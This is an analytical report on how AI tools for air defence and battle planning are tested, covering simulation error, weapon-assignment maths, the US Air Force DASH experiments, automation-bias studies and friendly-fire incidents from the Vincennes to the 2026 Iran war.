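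HAVE REMY's 100 test points can't give a meaningful bound on reliability, because they covered several agents and scenarios, including some where the missile could not be avoided, and the engineers kept changing the software. Autonomy Global describes updates made almost overnight between flights. A success with one version is weak evidence about the next. This is a good way to improve software quickly, but to measure how reliable the result is, a team would have to freeze one version and fly it repeatedly.

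### A million runs with the wrong missile

Real trials are scarce, but a computer can simulate a million engagements overnight. This makes one kind of error, sampling error, very small. If an agent evades the missile in 95% of simulated runs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about ±4 percentage points after 100 runs and ±0.04 points after a million.

That margin describes how precisely testers know the success rate inside the simulator. If the real missile turns more sharply than the simulated one, the agent's true success rate may be 90%. A million simulated runs would still put it between 94.96% and 95.04%, about five points too high, and ten million would narrow that range without correcting the error. In its manual, DoD says that more samples reduce *statistical* uncertainty, which comes from chance, but not *systematic* uncertainty, which comes from a constant error in the measurement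 or the model.

Both errors fit into one formula. If b is the simulator's own error, p is the success rate in the simulator and n is the number of runs, then

typical error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

With b at five points, the typical error is 5.5 points after 100 runs and 5.0 after a million, and more runs can't bring it below 5.0. Live trials have no b if they match real use. With a true success rate of 90%, 36 such trials also have a typical error of five points, so in this example they would be as accurate as an unlimited number of simulated ones.

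Nobody knows b without live data. Testers who compared only successes and failures would need roughly 150 live trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true success rate was 90% rather than 95%. They can learn more from each flight if they also compare the aircraft's path with the simulated path second by second, because an error in the simulated drag makes the two paths differ long before it changes a result. HAVE REMY took a step towards this kind of comparison. Lockheed Martin mentions monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation, but gives no results from it.

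Lockheed's engineers also recreated in their simulator the behaviour they had seen in flight. That is a good way to improve a simulator, but the flights used to adjust it cannot also serve as an independent check on it. Under the DoD manual, validating the simulator would require new flights.

HAVE REMY could not measure b for the missile, because the flights used a simulated missile, as the training did. If both used the same model, any error in it would have affected both equally, so agreement between them would be no evidence that the model was right.

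A Chinese study reported in 2026 also relied on simulation, in this case to test a sensor model. An Jiangshan and colleagues built a small model, intended for air-to-air missiles, that recognises aircraft by their heat. TechRadar's *China says new AI missile system can track US F-35s*, which relies on a report in the South China Morning Post, puts the model's accuracy above 90% in laboratory tests on simulated heat patterns of the American F-22 and F-35. Its performance against real aircraft remains unverified.

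The researchers presumably had few, if any, measurements of the real aircraft's heat from many angles and at many speeds. Their test therefore shows only that the model can tell their simulated F-35 from the other objects in their data. Its accuracy on real aircraft could be close to 90% or far lower, and more simulated images would not show which. In the 2021 Air Force program, accuracy fell to about 25% after a change of sensor and angle, which shows how large the drop can be. The test also does not support the headline's claim that the system can "track" F-35s, because it measured recognition, not tracking.

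### What simulation does well

Despite these limits, no air-defence system could be developed without simulation. DoD lists three uses for it in operational testing: representing threats that testers can't obtain, creating situations too large or dangerous to stage, and adding forces that aren't available. Testing a defence against a raid by 200 cruise missiles on a city would require simulation for all three reasons.

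Simulation is also the only practical way to study rare events. Suppose a software fault appears once in 10,000 engagements, when two tracks cross at a particular angle. A hundred live tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A million simulated runs would produce it about 100 times, and testers can generate crossing tracks on purpose. Simulation can reveal the fault only if the simulator represents whatever triggers it.

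Engineers can repeat a simulated raid exactly, which is impossible in the air. Suppose they replay the same 1,000 raids after changing the software, and the new version stops 40 raids that the old one didn't but fails to stop 10 that the old one did. The weather, routes and noise were identical, so the software change caused the difference. Testers can also give people and planning software the same problem, as the Air Force did in its DASH experiments, which the next section covers.

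Comparisons of this kind are usually more reliable than absolute figures. If the simulated missile is a little too slow, both versions score better than they should, but the better one will probably still score higher. The comparison can mislead when the error helps one version more than the other, for example when an agent relies on a manoeuvre that only works against slow missiles. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the comparison with faster missiles. If a small change in speed changes the ranking, they need better data on the real missile before they choose.

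Perhaps the greatest benefit of simulated tests is that software can fail in them without killing anyone. Failures are also easier to interpret than successes. If an agent flies into the ground even once in a simulator that models the ground and the aircraft well, engineers know that something needs fixing. A thousand successful runs may only mean that the simulator was too easy. A failure may also come from an error in the simulator, so engineers have to find its cause before they change the agent. They can do this by replaying the run one step at a time.

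## How good are the machine's recommendations on what to do?

Even when defenders know where every missile in a raid is, they may have too few interceptors to shoot at them all. Software can help them choose which missiles to leave alone.

Threat evaluation and weapon assignment turn this choice into a calculation. Threat evaluation gives each threat i a value V_i, the damage it would do if it got through. Weapon assignment then looks for the set of shots that makes the expected damage as small as possible:

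expected damage = Σ_i V_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij)

Here p_ij is the probability that weapon j destroys threat i, and the product covers only the weapons assigned to that threat. The product is the threat's chance of surviving all of them, provided they hit or miss independently. A threat with no weapon assigned survives with probability 1. Each weapon can be assigned to only one threat.

### Two interceptors and three threats

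Suppose threats A, B and C would do 10, 6 and 3 units of damage, and the defenders have two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a hit. The table shows the expected damage for every way to fire both. The last column gives the expected damage if A is a harmless decoy.

| Interceptors fired at | All three are missiles | A is a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| A twice | 9.9 | 9.0 |
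| A and C | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| B and C | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| B twice | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| C twice | 16.3 | 6.3 |

If all three are missiles, the best choice is to fire one shot each at A and B. If A is a decoy, the best choice is to fire at B and C, but software that mistakes A for a missile still fires at A and B. The expected damage is then 4.8 instead of 2.7, even though the software made the best choice for three missiles. The opposite mistake is worse in this example, because if A is a missile and the software labels it an airliner, it fires at B and C and the expected damage rises from 7.8 to 12.7.

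The best choice is much less sensitive to the damage figures. It would still be A and B if B's value were anything from 3 to 33. Commanders can therefore work with rough values in a case like this one, but they still need the correct identity.

Software can allow for doubt about A by multiplying its value by q, the probability that it is a missile. Firing at A is then better than firing at C if 10q > 3, which requires a probability just above 30%. But if A could instead be an airliner, and commanders count destroying one as 100 units of damage, the condition becomes 10q − 100(1 − q) > 3, which requires a probability of about 94%. Like the earlier 91% threshold for firing, these thresholds work only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated.

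Finding the best assignment is easy when the interceptors are identical. The software assigns them one at a time, each to the threat where it prevents the most additional damage. The first goes to threat A, where it prevents 7 units of damage. The second would prevent only 2.1 more there, so it goes to threat B, where it prevents 4.2.

This method can fail when the launchers differ. Suppose one launcher has a 75% chance of hitting A and a 70% chance of hitting B, while the other can reach only A, with a 70% chance of hitting it. The method takes the largest gain first, so it sends the better launcher's interceptor to A. The other launcher then has to fire at A too, and together they prevent 9.25 units. Using the better launcher against B and the other against A prevents 11.2 units. With 20 different launchers and 30 threats, there are 30^20 possible assignments, about 3.5 × 10^29, which is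 too many for software to try. If a learned model does the search instead, engineers can compare its answers with the exact ones on small problems.

The formula also treats the raid as a single salvo. Two interceptors fired together stop one missile 91% of the time. Firing the second only if the first misses is just as effective and uses 1.3 interceptors on average, but the defenders need time for the second shot. Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion*, mention earlier work in which Liles, Robbins and Lunday treat target assignment as a series of such decisions, for an aircraft defending a valuable asset against cruise missiles.

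### DASH-1 and DASH-2

This formula leaves out much of a course of action, such as routes, fuel, jamming and supporting aircraft. No equation gives the right answer, so someone has to judge whether a plan would work. The US Air Force has faced this problem since 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week event, software teams write planning tools alongside military operators, who then use them in a simulated battle.

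In April 2025, DASH-1 tested the early planning step of deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in response to an object. These could include rescue and resupply as well as attack. Henley (2025) describes the test in an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat, first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then used the tools in similar but not identical scenarios.

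Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions as the humans alone. Its errors were "on par with human error", according to Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team. If he meant the error rate, the software also produced three times as many wrong solutions. The crews may also have done better with the software because they used it in the second phase, after practising on a similar problem. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

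DASH-2, in July 2025, came closer to weapon assignment. Seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. At a conference that September, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the project, said the software generated 10 courses of action in about 8 seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan.

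Other officials gave different figures. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the project, as saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, whereas Claude's figures, 10 options against three, give a factor of 3.3. These numbers may describe different tools or different parts of the task. All of them show a large gain in speed, but none is precise enough to base a purchase on.

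The accounts of quality also seem to conflict. The U.S. Department of War called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", while Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both can be true if many of the human plans were not viable either, but neither account gives a human error rate for DASH-2. According to the official account, one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. So about 30% of at least one tool's recommendations were invalid, and the figure of more than 90% is a projection.

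In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave an example of the errors. The software might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloudy skies. The plan would look sensible to anyone who didn't check the forecast. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week development period, which was too short for enough checks, and expected a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

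The number of recommendations makes them harder to check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be wrong, and a person would need two and a half hours to check all 300 at 30 seconds each. The software ranked its recommendations, so a crew would probably look only at the top few. The useful figure would then be the percentage of those few that were valid, which the Air Force's account of DASH-2 does not include.

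### 97% against 48%

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 and tested whole courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with six industry teams and one military team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The software could produce a plan in under a minute, while the human planners typically took about 19 minutes.

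The 97% is the result for the best of several systems, while the 48% is typical human performance. A fair comparison would be between the best system and the best crew, or the average system and the average crew, but Henley gives no results for the other systems and no range for the humans.

The best of several scores also tends to overstate how good the winner is. If 97% is a rounded share of plans, the judges must have assessed at least 29 of them, because no score on fewer plans rounds to 97%. With exactly 29 plans, the true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 99.9%. If seven systems were all 85% reliable, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them got 28 or more right out of 29. The number of plans may have been much larger, but the official account does not give it.

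It also does not name the judges or define "viable and tactically valid". These details matter because experienced planners can disagree about whether a risky plan is acceptable. If the judges knew which plans came from a machine, that could have biased them for or against those plans. Outsiders could check the result if the scenarios, plans and scores were published, but the public accounts of DASH-3 contain only summary figures.

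Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them work outside their normal training. Their tasks included planning an airstrike, gathering intelligence on an unusual electronic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Most had trained for air operations, and one enlisted participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They also used unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data.

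Humans and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of weapons and their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best system had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. This preparation was legitimate, but a crew in a real crisis may have nobody to do it.

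The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how trained planners perform on familiar problems. DASH-3 is better evidence for the narrower claim that well-prepared software can apply a large amount of new information faster and more consistently than people who have just read it. Even that claim depends on judges about whom the public knows nothing.

Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, a term for false or invented output from AI models. Henley defines them as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", which, taken literally, would include any plan that failed the test. Even the best system produced some failed plans, so the team presumably meant something narrower, such as invented weapons or places. The DASH-2 plan that ignored the clouds would fail without being a hallucination in that sense.

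We can't tell from DASH-3 whether the developers fixed that error, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff added weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A system could score 97% in such a test and still send an infrared-guided weapon into cloud.

### Ten plans at 97%

A tool that offers a commander ten plans gives more room for error than a single score suggests. If each plan has a 97% chance of being viable, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are viable is

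0.97^10 = 0.74

In about one case in four, then, at least one of the ten plans would not work. A commander who carries out all ten, perhaps against ten targets, should expect a failure that often, while one who picks a single plan at random has a 3% chance of choosing a bad one.

However, plans from one program are rarely independent. If the software doesn't account for cloud, every plan it proposes that relies on infrared has the same fault on a cloudy day. In the extreme case, all ten plans are viable 97% of the time and all ten fail the other 3%. Sets containing a failed plan are then rarer than if the plans failed independently, but when one occurs, the commander has no good alternative. Ten variations on one idea give less protection than three plans made by different people or different programs.

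First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work. When an operator revises the software's output in this way, the quality of the final plan matters most, but the 97% figure covers only the machine's recommendations. The next section discusses whether a crew would notice the faulty recommendations or accept them out of *automation bias*.

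### Chaining the tools together

Generating a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can carry out. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. But Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that some operators "would love to have them tomorrow", though the tools were not perfect.

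In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of the steps in an experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint). One program recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the forces that could do it, and a third added the support they would need. Programs from different companies exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

An error in an early step can make the later steps wrong too. If three programs run in sequence, each is independently right 97% of the time, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the whole chain is right 91% of the time. With 13 steps, the figure falls to 67%. People can catch errors between steps, but every check uses some of the time that the software saves.

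MASH could have measured this effect, but the Air Force released no viability figures. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data was still being analysed and that early trends showed much faster decisions. The most concrete number comes from a captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. A week earlier, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and with the tool it completed five or six. The team had also practised for a week by then, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

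Another DASH took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Henley's official U.S. Air Force report, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). The researchers measured runs with and without the companies' tools and showed the results to operators and developers straight away. The report contains no figures for speed or viability. It quotes Ohlund on a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are more realistic, but they will make any single percentage harder to interpret, because judges will disagree more often about which plans are good.

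### How much of this applies to air defence

The DASH experiments tested battle planning, including strikes, so their results apply only partly to air defence. The weapon matching in DASH-2 was the closest task to weapon assignment in air defence, but the operators started with an identified target, and the decoy example shows how much can go wrong before a target is identified. Air defenders also have less room to delay, because waiting may lose them the chance to shoot, whereas an attacker who is unsure of a target can often postpone the strike.

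The gain in speed also means less than it seems, because the human planners in DASH-2 needed 16 minutes and no air-defence crew could take that long during a raid. A cruise missile at 800 km/h covers more than 210 km in that time. A new air-defence tool has to do better than a trained crew using the rule-based software of Patriot or Aegis, and DASH did not include that comparison. The results may be more relevant to the hours before an attack, when staff decide where to place launchers and which sites to protect.

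### Risk estimates for a drone operator

Software can also estimate the risk of each option and leave the choice to the operator. Scukins and colleagues, most of them at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, built such a tool in 2024 for the operator of a drone facing several missiles at once. In that situation people tend to concentrate on one threat and lose track of the others.

The researchers simulated an uncrewed F-16 against a single missile. They ran 50,000 engagements for each of eight fixed manoeuvres, one per compass direction, and recorded the miss distance (how close the missile came). They then trained a separate neural network for each manoeuvre to predict that distance from the aircraft's state and an estimate of where and when the missile was launched.

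When there are several missiles, the tool predicts a miss distance for each one and scores each direction by the smallest, because the closest missile is the most dangerous. For example, if one direction gives distances of 5, 6 and 7 km and another gives 3, 8 and 9 km, the tool scores them as 5 and 3 km and recommends the first, although the second has the higher average. It displays the scores for all eight directions as a coloured ring around the aircraft, so an operator can accept more risk for the sake of the mission. A calculation for six missiles took 0.18 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

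In one of the study's three example scenarios, four missiles were launched from close range, and the tool correctly showed that no direction was safe. In another, six missiles came from farther away than the 40 to 80 km in the training data, and Scukins and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates were overconfident. The simulated aircraft survived, but one survival is weak evidence that such estimates can be trusted outside the training range.

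The tool can turn uncertainty about the launch into a statement such as "with 90% certainty, the miss distance will exceed 5 km". That 90% accounts only for errors in the sensor readings and assumes that the simulated missile behaves like the real one. The researchers warn that the predictions will be too optimistic if the real missile performs better. They did not test the display on operators, so the study can't show whether the coloured ring improves decisions.

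*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) presents a program that searches tactical manuals and uses a language model to write answers. Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions at 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 on average, depending on the model. These ratings are encouraging for a training aid, but three pilots' opinions of written answers are very weak evidence about decisions in flight. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army project to let commanders simulate courses of action during an operation. The work is unfinished, and its early experiments showed both benefits and practical constraints.

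One AI tool already used in combat delivers intelligence but does not estimate risk. During the American operation against Iran in 2026, Air Force special operations crews used it to convert top-secret threat intelligence to a lower classification and send it to cockpits and drone control stations. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told the Senate that this took two to three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Faster warnings very plausibly help crews avoid missile batteries. Conley also said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days, but he gave no number and no estimate of how many would have been lost without it.

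## Can human operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Whether a crew can correct a wrong label depends first on how much time it has. Suppose a missile flies 5 metres above the sea at 300 metres a second. A radar 15 metres above the water can first detect it at about 25 km, by the horizon formula in the first section, and the missile arrives 83 seconds later.

The crew has only part of the 83 seconds to make a judgement. If the radar sweeps every ten seconds and needs three detections to confirm a track, the crew has nothing to judge for the first 20 seconds. This example also assumes that the defenders have to hit the missile at least 5 km away, that the launcher fires 5 seconds after the order, and that the interceptor averages 800 metres a second. The missile passes the 5 km line after 67 seconds, and the interceptor takes about 6 seconds to get there, so the order has to come by second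 55, which leaves the crew 35 seconds for judgement.

A crew that wants to fire once, check the result and fire again has less time to decide. If the check takes 5 seconds, the first interceptor must reach the missile by second 50, when the missile is still almost 10 km away. The interceptor's flight takes 12 seconds, so the crew must give the first order by second 33, which leaves only 13 seconds for judgement.

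| Seconds after first detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | The radar confirms the track |
| 33 | Last moment to order the first of two successive shots |
| 55 | Last moment to order any shot |
| 67 | The missile passes the 5 km line |
| 83 | The missile arrives |

A crew that takes the full 35 seconds to decide can still fire two interceptors, but it has to fire them together, so it can't save the second if the first hits.

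These figures depend on the assumptions. An airborne radar would see the missile much earlier, and a faster radar would confirm the track within a few seconds. But if four missiles arrive together and one person has to judge them all, 13 seconds leaves about three for each. Moving that person from *in* the loop to *on* the loop adds no time, because they still have to notice the error and stop the system before it fires.

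### How much safety an operator adds

Suppose the software labels 2% of friendly aircraft as hostile, and an operator who checks the labels catches 80% of those errors. The share of friendly aircraft that still end up labelled hostile is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. In general, if e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the operator catches,

remaining error = e × (1 − c)

An operator can catch the software's mistake only with information that the same fault has not affected. Suppose half of the software's mistakes happen because an aircraft's transponder reply did not arrive. If the operator's only evidence is the same missing reply, he or she catches none of those mistakes. If the operator still catches 80% of the others, the share of all mistakes caught, c, falls to 40%, and the remaining error triples to 1.2%. Adding a second and third operator who look at the same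 display would hardly help.

Operators also overturn labels that were right. If w is the share of correct labels that they wrongly change, the full formula is

total error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

With e at 2%, c at 80% and w at 2%, the total error is 2.4%, which is higher than the software's own 2%. The operator reduces the error only by overturning fewer than about 1.6% of the correct labels. If the software is wrong only 0.1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.08%. So the more accurate the software is, the fewer correct labels an operator can overturn and still improve on it.

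### Why people accept a wrong answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Following a machine is not a bias in itself. If the software is right 98% of the time, someone with no other information should usually accept its answer.

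*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task close to air defence. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some or all of the identifying features were hidden.

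In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. Four of the eight kinds of recommendation were wrong, so the advice probably contradicted participants' initial answers about half the time. If they switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of those cases. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder conditions raised it by 3.5 points.

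Horowitz and Kahn also combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Reliance on AI may therefore increase with a little knowledge and decrease with a lot. The estimate for the top is the least certain because few participants scored that high, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

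A bigger weakness of the experiment is that participants could barely do the task. When they practised without a time limit, they got an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft right, or 53%, when guessing would have got 50%. They therefore had good reason to listen to an aid that they believed had been trained for the task. The switching rate also counts changes to right and wrong answers together, so it measures how much people rely on advice but not how often they ignore good evidence of their own.

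Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public can stand in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. Their argument is not very convincing, because a trained air defender presumably does much better than chance and has radar and transponder data as well as pictures.

Professionals took part in a smaller body of research on air traffic control, where the task is to notice when two aircraft will come too close. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected such conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without any. When the automation made errors, their performance fell significantly. Its misses seemed to reduce performance more than its false alarms, but the difference was only marginal.

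The controllers also felt more confident about working without the automation when they had the imperfect version than the reliable one. The errors had apparently reminded them to rely on themselves, but this did not keep their performance up.

### Distrust and lost practice

A crew can also trust a machine too little. As an earlier section showed, most alarms may be false even when the detector is good, and after weeks of false alarms people learn to ignore them. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. Suppose a detector reports 93% of missiles but the crew acts on only 60% of its alarms, so the defence responds to 56% of missiles. With a detector that reported 99%, the same crew would still respond to only 59%. If the crew acted on 90% of the original detector's alarms, it would respond to 84%.

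Loss of skill takes longer to show. Kahn and colleagues describe the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice on the aircraft led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft. They received a stall warning, but among so many other alerts that they had great difficulty recognising what was happening. The accident raised concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills by giving them fewer chances to fly in difficult conditions.

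People who check a machine's labels can miss its errors because they see them so rarely. If software mislabels one track in 10,000 and an operator checks 50 a day, the operator will encounter an error about once every 200 working days. To catch these errors, operators probably need regular exercises in which instructors insert false labels without telling them when.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Three shootdowns by American forces show how crews, equipment and training interact. None is known to have involved machine learning. The systems involved, Patriot and Aegis, used the rule-based programs described in the first section.

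In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had worked correctly, identifying the aircraft as civilian and showing that it was climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, as it would in an attack.

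The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. By Bayes' rule, people who already consider an attack likely need little further evidence to believe that one has begun. This may explain why too few people questioned the report that the aircraft was descending, but it cannot explain why the report was wrong about an aircraft that was climbing.

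Navy training did not encourage blind trust in Aegis. Several sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do the work by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy manual's warning that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction. Under the same manual, crews who are short of time and can't get the correct reply must assume the contact is an enemy. The manual dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier.

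In the formula above, the Vincennes case falls under w, the correct outputs that people overturn. An automatic mode using the system's own data might not have fired on the airliner, depending on the criteria the crew had set.

### Patriot, 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these two accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft.

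Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, and a semi-automatic mode, in which it ranks the threats and a person orders the shot. In some of the incidents it was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator looked at a wrongly identified track and ordered the shot.

Army guidance from 2002 made the automatic mode the default, on the grounds that operators have very little time to decide when facing a ballistic missile. This is true of a warhead that covers several kilometres a second, but an aircraft is much slower. If software mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the error also makes the crew believe it has no time to check.

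Kahn and colleagues report that critics faulted the training for drilling crews in routines instead of having them practise judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that both human and machine failures had contributed, and criticised the system's displays and software as well as how the Army operated it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a researcher who argued that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in practice fully automatic, in which case c in the formula is close to zero.

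In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. This common assurance does not guarantee that operators will catch the machine's mistakes, because a human also made the final decision in some of the Patriot incidents.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The best-documented recent case took place in the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024. Hours after the carrier Harry S. Truman's group launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

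The ship had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and most had problems. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query and waits for a coded reply. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly and sometimes displayed old data. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and a surveillance aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

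The two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and neither account makes clear whether software or a sailor assigned the label. The crew then mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, at a time when the Houthis were firing drones and missiles at the group. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed and that Link 16 and IFF were working.

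That last belief changed what a missing reply meant. Suppose a working IFF system gets no reply from 2% of friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of a missile by 50. But if the equipment is out of order half the time, it gets no reply from 51% of friendly aircraft, and a missing reply only roughly doubles the odds. A sailor who does not know about the fault will overestimate the odds of a missile by a factor of about 25.

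The Navy had given Gettysburg's crew little chance to learn how the group worked. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. It was responsible for the group's air defence but did not take part in planning that day's strikes. The air-defence briefing for the carrier's aircraft did not reach every unit involved, and crews had not properly reported the equipment failures to their superiors.

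After the first shot, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The second shot came within about a minute of the first, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Being able to stop the system would have protected the second jet only if the warning had reached the right person and led to an order within seconds.

Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion as contributing causes. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only that summary might think the shooting was purely human error.

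Yet Navy officials told TWZ that an IFF software problem found after the shooting affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, not from the technology itself. The Gettysburg case only partly supports that argument, because the crew trusted its equipment too much, but the equipment also had faults that better training would not have fixed.

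### Misidentification in the 2026 Iran war

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

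The cause may have been a pilot rather than the ground-based missile batteries that "air defences" suggests. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. In June, three men said on Iranian state television that they had flown an attack on an American base in Kuwait and that their intrusion had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). The claim is plausible, because enemy jets in the area make a friendly one look more suspicious, but the men had an obvious interest in taking credit.

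The cause is less certain in a second case, the crash of an American F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) lists friendly fire, enemy fire and mechanical failure as possible causes. An unnamed American official said near-misses between friendly forces were common in the strait because aircraft have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are trying to stop.

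There is no public evidence that AI contributed to either loss. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired at the F-15Es, the case would show how badly people can misidentify aircraft on their own.

### The case for automation

People who want more automation can therefore cite the same history as people who want less. The Vincennes crew had correct data and misreported it. An attack on another ship the year before does not affect how a computer assesses a threat, unless someone has programmed it to, and a computer does not lose track of 30 aircraft because two of them are shooting. In the time budget above, a crew facing four missiles has about three seconds for each. If a person must approve every shot, some missiles may get through, or the person may approve every shot without checking it.

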